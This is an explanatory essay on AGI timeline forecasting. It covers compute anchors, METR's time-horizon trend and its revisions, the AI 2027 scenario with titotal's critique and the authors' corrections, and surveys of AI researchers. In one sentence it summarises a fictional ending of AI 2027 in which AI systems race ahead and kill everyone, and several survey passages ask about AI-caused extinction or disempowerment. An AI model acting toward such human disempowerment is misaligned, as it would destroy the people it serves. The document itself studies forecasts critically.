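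Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and a new idea can reduce it suddenly. He therefore thought people could learn very little about the date from Cotra's calculation, even if every trend in it held. He also thought, on other grounds, that her dates were too late.

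Cotra's method differs from Moravec's because she estimated the computation needed to train a system, which is far more than is needed to run it. Karnofsky also defended the anchors as a way to bound the date more than to pinpoint it. He argued that if brute-force training on a very large scale would eventually produce transformative AI, it should arrive by about the time somebody can afford that much training, and a new method could only bring it forward. Yudkowsky replied, in the same dialogue, that such a limit is also an overestimate by design. He added that people who don't know how to build AI might waste far more computation than biology did, in which case the estimate wouldn't even be an upper limit.

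So far, progress has fit Cotra's approach better than Yudkowsky's. Language models improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, and Alexander found no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before the 2050s either because existing methods worked sooner or because somebody found better ones, and many forecasters now think the first is likely. His objection still applies to estimates of the computation needed. The brain is a reason to think some amount is enough, but a poor reason to prefer 10³³ FLOP to 10³⁰. With computation growing 10.7 times a year, that difference shifts the forecast by about three years.

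### Measuring a time horizon

METR tests what models can do instead of comparing them with brains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper used 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run about thirty times faster took eight hours.

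To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

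Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models nearly always do better on shorter tasks, and METR fits a curve to this pattern:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and an illustrative β of 0.9, the curve gives a 78% chance on a half-hour task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour one. The same model's 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

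A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

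To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR is more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's result and leave the slope much the same.

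### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, removed some faulty ones and re-tested 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times, in days, on the two suites:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revised figure for the period since 2019 uses the old results for models from before 2023. Both suites suggest that progress sped up, but the size of the increase depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. These long tasks most affect the newest models' results.

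In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. It had been fitting the curves with a penalty that made them too shallow, and removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tries other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours:

- Pretending that it had passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon to 9 hours. A better record produced a worse score because the curve no longer had to allow for odd failures on easy tasks, and so could fall more steeply.
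- Using only the tasks that METR had kept private lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- A rough correction for errors in the human times lowered it to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warned that this correction was very uncertain.

All these results fall inside the published confidence interval, which for recent models often runs from half the estimate to double it. METR thinks the choice of tasks causes more error than the choice of curve.

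By May the suite was nearly too easy to measure the models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on the page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve at long task lengths. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days on each. A participant in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong discussion of the error bars, said that even the incomplete set of human times had taken several researcher-years.

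### From hours to a date

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable, and that its successors continue the trend. A full-time working month is about 167 hours. Getting there takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. The table gives the waiting time for three doubling times, with dates counted from May 2026:

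| Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (July 2027) | 28 months (September 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

METR's data support each of these rates. The first is the rate since 2024, the second is close to the rate since 2023, and the third is the rate since 2019. So people who agree about every measurement can make forecasts more than three years apart because they chose different trends and targets. An error in the starting point matters less. If the model's true horizon was 8 hours, reaching the target takes one more doubling, which adds three to seven months.

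A forecaster who uses the 89-day rate assumes that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue. One possible cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, which AI companies expanded rapidly from a small base. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of what companies spend on computing and can no longer grow so fast. The seven-month rate is based on a longer record, but that record includes models such as GPT-2 that have little in common with current ones.

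The doubling time might also change as horizons grow. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since an AGI could presumably finish a task of any length that a person could. But there is little data on how much faster. He notes that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, concludes that several growth curves fit the existing results about equally well.

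The dates also depend on the success rate required, and many employers would not hand over work to a machine that fails half the time. If 80% horizons are five times shorter than 50% horizons, AI reaches 80% reliability on month-long tasks 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 16 months, after it reaches 50%. The reanalysis argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, but it finds that correcting this would delay the dates by at most about a year.

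Neither target in the table is AGI. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take months involve other people, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. Forecasters still have to decide which horizon is long enough, much as Cotra had to decide how much computation was enough. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development.

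### The critics of the task suite

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care METR had taken over its problems but thought the graph's vertical axis made little sense. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length. Marcus and Davis thought one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that took people 30 seconds on average, and another that took 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 might score 50% on both. They also asked where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years. They thought nobody could use such a graph to predict what future systems would do, least of all outside software.

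Within METR's own suite, the time a task takes humans predicts models' success better than Marcus and Davis allow. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of this time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates. But Kwa concedes that this doesn't hold for every set of tasks. OpenAI found no such relation on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, using each job's price as a rough measure of the work involved. Kwa doesn't know why.

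METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the objection about software by applying the method to other benchmarks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, screen use would trail software by about two years. Marcus and Davis were therefore right that a software horizon does not measure AI in general, although progress in other fields has also been fast.

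In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin attacked the graph in more detail and concluded that it "cannot be saved". METR did not comment before the essay appeared, but it has addressed most of Witkin's points in its own publications.

Some criticisms concern the tasks. METR had scored the longer ones for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as scarce resources or a changing environment, and Witkin noted that no model had passed more than 30% of the messier half. Kwa and colleagues had reported that models do worse on messy tasks, but also that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves. Witkin also estimated that about a third of the task families from HCAST, the main source of tasks, had public solutions that models might have memorised. When METR left out the public tasks in a test in March, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10% for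 most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the few public ones that involve making a program run faster or score higher.

The small number of tasks is a problem. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that decided the results for most of 2025, and their topics were public. A company could have improved its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

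Witkin's more serious complaint is about the people METR timed. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and about three completed each HCAST task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so Witkin thought most would have earned more by working slowly. When METR tried the method on problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert at work would need, and says they are best read as the time a new employee or a freelancer would take. But METR also ignored failed attempts, and Kwa says counting them would have made its times longer.

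METR's main defence is that its trend would hold even if all the task times were wrong by a factor of ten. If that error were the same for every task, it would delay the trend by 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 23 months. Witkin replied that the error probably varies between tasks. An expert can hardly save much time on a ten-second question but might save many hours on a long project, so the times for long tasks may be the most exaggerated.

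Overstated task times can make a forecast much too short. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but become steadily more exaggerated for longer ones, until they are five times too long for tasks it rates at eight hours. Over that range METR would count 8.9 doublings where there were only 6.6, so a doubling time it put at 7 months should be about 9.5. A model measured at 16 hours would have an actual horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, so it would need six doublings to reach a working month and would take 57 months instead of 24.

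The factor of five is only an illustration, and nobody knows how the exaggeration varies with length. Kwa argues that such an error would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. In the example the doubling time rises by about a third, so he is roughly right about the rate, but the date changes by almost three years. Kwa also says his colleague Tom Cunningham worries that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human times. Timing more experts on long tasks would help settle this.

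### Forecasting without a tested theory

In a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no reference class of similar past events and no tested theory from which to derive its probability. The essay was titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth using laws of motion that have been tested for centuries. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor called putting a number on it "pseudo-quantification". A good record on questions about next year's elections doesn't show that someone can judge the chance of human extinction. They concluded that governments should not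 base policy on such numbers.

The argument targeted p(doom), and timelines are somewhat better supported. Forecasters have several years of data on computing power and the length of tasks AI models can complete, and they can check each new model against the trend. But nobody has a tested theory of how much computation, or how long a task, is enough for AGI, so the argument applies in full to that step of both methods.

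Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful even for rare or unique events and can help with policy. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus. Aryeh Englander replied in the comments under the essay, on the site then called AI Snake Oil. He was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable, but wrote that in that case Narayanan and Kapoor could not be confident in either of their own claims, that restricting AI would be unnecessary and that it would make the danger worse.

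Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do good across a wide range of estimates of AI risk. This is sensible where such policies exist, but a government still has to choose the range. If the range includes zero, a policy qualifies only if it is justified for reasons other than AI risk, which rules out expensive precautions against AI alone.

Officials also rarely need an exact figure. In the earlier example, a $10 billion programme was worth funding if the chance of AGI within ten years was above 2.5%. An official who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both fund the programme, and they would waste time arguing over which estimate is right. The assumptions behind two estimates are worth examining when one is above the threshold and the other is below it.

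## AI 2027: a forecast published, attacked and revised

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to use METR's time horizons. It is a story that describes, month by month, how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors published it on 3 April 2025 with the reasoning and code behind its dates, so anyone could check them. Within a year, critics had found mistakes, and the authors had moved their dates first later and then earlier.

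### The story and the medians

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written a well-regarded AI scenario in 2021, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But its research speeds up only fourfold, because there are bottlenecks elsewhere and each extra programmer helps less than the last. By August an AI surpasses people at all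 AI research, and superintelligence follows in December. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which people slow down and survive.

The authors did not think all of this was likely to happen. Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even when each is unlikely. He also said the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

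By the time of publication their medians were later. The technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gave separate dates for the superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch was 2033.

The authors called 2027 their modal year, meaning the single most likely one. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less would also call it the modal year, while thinking it 80% likely to be wrong. A footnote in the original mentioned the difference, and a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* explains that it had been too late to rewrite the story for a later median. Many readers missed the footnote. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a notice near the top of the web version of AI Futures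 Project's *AI 2027*, saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027.

### The audience

The New York Times covered AI 2027 on the day it was published. A Lawfare podcast episode less than two weeks later, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), noted how much attention the scenario had already attracted. The team counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 viewers of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views.

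It also reached people in government. Vice-President JD Vance told a New York Times columnist in May 2025 that he had read it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, congressional staffers have played the team's tabletop exercise. The game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, and begins in April 2027, just after OpenBrain has built its superhuman coder. None of this shows that officials believed the dates or changed a policy because of them.

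### A curve that reaches infinity

The team used two models to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extended METR's trend from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to project when the horizon would reach the length a superhuman coder needs. Lifland put that length at ten working years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, while Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. If a working year is 2,000 hours, these thresholds were about 16 and 10 doublings away.

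Both forecasters expected a doubling to take about 4.5 months at first. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this rate would hold steady, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance of a slowdown. Jurkovic's figures were similar. They thought doublings might get faster because, for people at least, going from one-month projects to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two.

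If the first doubling takes *T*, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. The first *n* doublings together take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + … = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*).

If *T* is 4 months, seven doublings take about 21 months, compared with 28 at a steady rate. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds 10*T*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite.

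An infinite horizon is not absurd in itself, but on this curve its date depends only on *T* and the 10%, not on today's horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's threshold was about 83 times Jurkovic's. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, Lifland's is 73 months away and Jurkovic's is 45. On the accelerating curve they are 37 and 29 months away, so two people who disagree widely about how capable the AI must be can still give dates only eight months apart.

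Lifland put more weight on the second model, which estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then how long it would take to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch used this model with its own estimates and got a median of 2032, while Lifland got 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. They disagreed most about how long AI would take to progress from tasks with a ready-made score to tasks without one. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for this, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18, partly because an AI would have to work out what dozens of people in an organisation want as their goals change. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method but warned that forecasting inside any model makes it hard to consider every factor.

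### titotal's critique

titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who writes on the EA Forum. titotal had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but kept seeing it spread and decided to read the code. On 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after the scenario came out, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the faults lay in the structure of the models as well as in the numbers.

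The supplement described the accelerating curve in a sentence and gave no equation. titotal wrote out the equation and used it to calculate the horizon in 2030. Because the curve reaches infinity before then, the result was a negative number of hours with an imaginary part. titotal accepted that the curve might still work as an approximation over a short period, but thought such an odd choice needed strong evidence.

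titotal also showed how little the starting point mattered. Suppose the target is seven doublings away, *T* is 4 months, and it then turns out that today's horizon is only about a thousandth of what METR measured. The target is now seventeen doublings away. At a steady rate, the extra ten doublings delay it by 40 months. On the accelerating curve the total rises from 21 months to 33, a delay of about 12. A Reddit user tried something more extreme and changed the starting horizon in the team's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

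The median in that test moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulation's runs used other curves. Lifland has also replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should lower the chance of acceleration too, because he thinks acceleration becomes more plausible at long horizons. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond case. The curve behaves less strangely with a realistic error, such as a horizon half as long as METR measured, where the date in the seven-doubling example slips by about two months instead of four.

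The choice of 10% matters more. With *T* at 4 months, sixteen doublings take 64 months at a steady rate, 45 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, and 33 months if each takes 10% less. The team had picked 10% without explaining why and had not allowed for uncertainty about it.

titotal found the arguments for acceleration weak too. One of them was that companies now release models sooner after training them, which the team thought would tilt the true trend further upwards. titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2022 and releases it seven months later, then finishes the next in January 2024 and releases it after one month. The models are 24 months apart, but their release dates are only 18 months apart, so anyone who goes by release dates will think progress was faster than it was. The authors later agreed that their argument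 was mistaken.

Another argument was that METR's time horizons had grown faster since 2024. titotal replied that many curves fit this speed-up, including a lasting shift to a faster steady rate and a one-off jump. Kwa's warning about the team's later model concerns the same assumption.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. In a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team said they disagreed with most of the criticisms and did not think the mistakes added up to a bad model. But AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded "a few outright errors". Lifland estimated that correcting everything titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

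More than half of that change came before titotal's post. In May 2025 Lifland had revised the simpler model in response to Johnson's suggestions, which moved its median to February 2029. The team had not properly allowed for diminishing returns in software research, and so had misjudged how fast research would speed up. Correcting this added about 13 months, the largest part of the change, although the strange curve got most of the attention. Making acceleration more likely at longer horizons added about 5 months, and uncertainty about the 10% added one.

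In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug of a related kind in the second model. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. They had meant to interpolate between the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed halfway there of

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code interpolated between the speeds themselves and got √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. The simulated AI therefore sped up research far too early, which brought the median forward by about nine months. The team also replaced a graph in the scenario because its curve had not come from their model.

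More broadly, they argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. They thought their model was the least bad available, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from. titotal objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously" and basing life decisions on them. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts titotal's findings but defends the use of imperfect models.

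Someone choosing a career has to guess anyway, but the model may make them too confident in that guess, because a simulation with thousands of runs looks more like a measurement than an opinion does. In December the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful in April, when most people were reading the forecast.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

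On 31 December 2025 the team replaced both models with a new one. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old ones, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point was lower. It also added a milestone, the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

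Some of the press took the new dates as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead replied in a post in January 2026. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they wrote that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

The dates then moved the other way:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
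| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo's figure for mid-2025 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote about titotal's critique soon after it appeared. Lifland's figure is his April forecast for the superhuman coder. The later rows are for the Automated Coder, so they are not strictly comparable with the first row. Lifland's last two dates come from a news item, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August 2026 the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that better modelling and evidence had made the team somewhat more confident.

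The authors changed their method as well as their dates, unlike believers who only move the date of a failed prophecy, and they did so before March 2027, the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. But nearly all the corrections of 2025 pushed the dates later. If the original mistakes had been random, about half of them should have made the forecast too late. This suggests a bias towards early dates, though critics were also mainly looking for reasons to think the forecast was too early.

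### Grading 2025

The scenario included figures for its first year that readers could check against events. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by mid-2025. The best published scores that August were about 75%. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expected AI companies' revenues to triple over the year and annual spending on data centres to double to $400 billion.

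The authors graded these predictions themselves and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Such a grade compares actual with predicted progress over the same period and averages the results across many quantities. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, the scenario predicted that the best agents would improve from 38% to 65% by mid-2025. If they had reached 56%, they would have gained 18 of the predicted 27 points, or two-thirds. The average depends on which quantities the authors chose to include and how they weighted them.

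At 65% of the pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The superhuman coder was due 23 months after publication, so it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months and arrive around November 2027. Stretching the calendar evenly probably dates the scenario's later events too early, because they depend on AI speeding up its own development. If useful AI researchers arrive late, everything they were supposed to accelerate will be delayed even more.

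The grade also covers the easiest part of the forecast. The authors wrote that their predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that their uncertainty grew substantially after that. Good marks for 2025 are evidence that they read those trends fairly well, but much weaker evidence about whether automated programmers would lead to superintelligence within nine months.

### Review before and after publication

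AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before it came out, and it names about eighty of them, including Bengio, Karnofsky, Cotra, Toner and the sceptic Gary Marcus. titotal noted that some reviewers had seen only parts of it. The team had also run about 25 tabletop exercises to test whether governments and companies would plausibly act as they do in the story.

FutureSearch provided the closest thing to an independent check of the dates. Its forecasters made their own estimates, and the AI 2027 team printed their median date, which was later, beside its own. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) remains online unchanged as a record of the disagreement. But the forecasters were putting their own numbers into the team's framework, not testing whether the framework behaved sensibly. The AI 2027 acknowledgements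 mention feedback on the text, the website and the forecasts, but no audit of the simulation. Most of the errors critics found were in the models and their code.

After publication, the team handled criticism better than most forecasters do. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, helped titotal check the critique, and dated many of its corrections. titotal didn't work on the project but was already part of the community, since the critique appeared on the EA Forum and Lifland already knew about it. The episode therefore counts against the claim that the community ignores criticism, but it doesn't show that the community would have listened as readily to a stranger.

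Most readers had visited the site before the corrections came. It drew nearly a million visitors within weeks, but the first revision came after a month, titotal's critique after eleven weeks and the admission of the bug after eight months. A reader who came in April and never returned would still have the uncorrected model in mind. Trying absurd inputs is a routine way to test a simulation, and a Reddit user did it unpaid. If someone had done this in March, the team could have dealt with the curve before publishing the date.

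## What people outside the community forecast

Most of the argument over *AI 2027* took place on the community's forums. If the evidence for short timelines and high risk is good, AI researchers, professional forecasters and investors with no ties to the community should reach similar conclusions. Many of them have moved towards the community's dates since 2022, but most still expect AGI later than Kokotajlo or Lifland do, and they put the chance of extinction far lower than the most worried insiders do. The gap is hard to measure because outsiders and insiders have often answered different questions.

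### Asking the researchers

Müller and Bostrom polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). The median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom was an insider, as were many of the respondents. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh noted that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The conference-goers had a median of 2040 and the cited authors 2050, so the choice of respondents could shift the date by about ten years.

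Oren Etzioni objected to that sample. In 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, when they expected superintelligence. Eighty replied, including Hinton. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never", which Etzioni took to mean experts were not worried. But a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would also have chosen "more than 25 years", so most of the answers were compatible with Bostrom's.

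AI Impacts avoids hand-picking its experts. Katja Grace, who leads it, has run four surveys, writing to every recent author at leading AI venues whom she and her colleagues could reach. The first two covered two conferences, and the later ones six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the project pays people to respond.

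The main question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average chance reaches 50%.

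| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people, 2,052 answered, and it removed those it had invited by mistake.

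The date for "every task" hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by twelve years over the next year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, had also put human-level machine intelligence at 2060. It included a small group who had also answered in 2016, and their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could have been chance. So researchers moved towards the community's view in the year after ChatGPT came out, rather than steadily over the whole period.

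By December 2024, their date was earlier than 2060, the date Karnofsky gave in 2021 for transformative AI. "Every task" is a demanding target because it includes plumbing and surgery. Their date was still more than a decade later than those of the *AI 2027* team, who were forecasting something narrower.

### Tasks and occupations

In the latest survey, the table's date for machines being able to do every occupation is 56 years later than its date for every task. In 2022 the difference was more than a century. The two dates should be nearly the same, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

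Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible cause is that people who get the occupation question start by considering particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and naming one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the later date might be the more careful answer. Or people may picture whole professions disappearing and allow for delays from laws and unions, although the question tells them to ignore adoption.

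The earlier date gets most of the publicity. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that leaving out the occupation answers biased her headline figure. AI Impacts chooses at random which respondents get which question, so the gap probably comes from the wording rather than from a difference between the two groups. A change of wording can shift the answer by half a century, so it would be a mistake to treat either year as the field's considered judgement.

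### Are present methods enough?

In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of short timelines often cite this figure. It supports LeCun's doubts about language models, but the panel did not ask when AGI would arrive, and someone can think that current methods will fail and still expect better ones soon.

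A small poll from October 2026 shows that people do combine these views. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers online about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These groups add up to 118%, so at least 18% held both opinions. The exact percentages mean little, because the sample was 103 people who chose to answer an online poll.

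### Who answers a survey about the end of the world

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts survey behind those headlines. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who feared people would lose power but survive could also have answered 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, told the magazine he had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a doomer's perspective.

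85% of the people invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) didn't reply. One reader suspected that those who did were more worried than the field as a whole, since researchers who weren't concerned might not have opened the survey.

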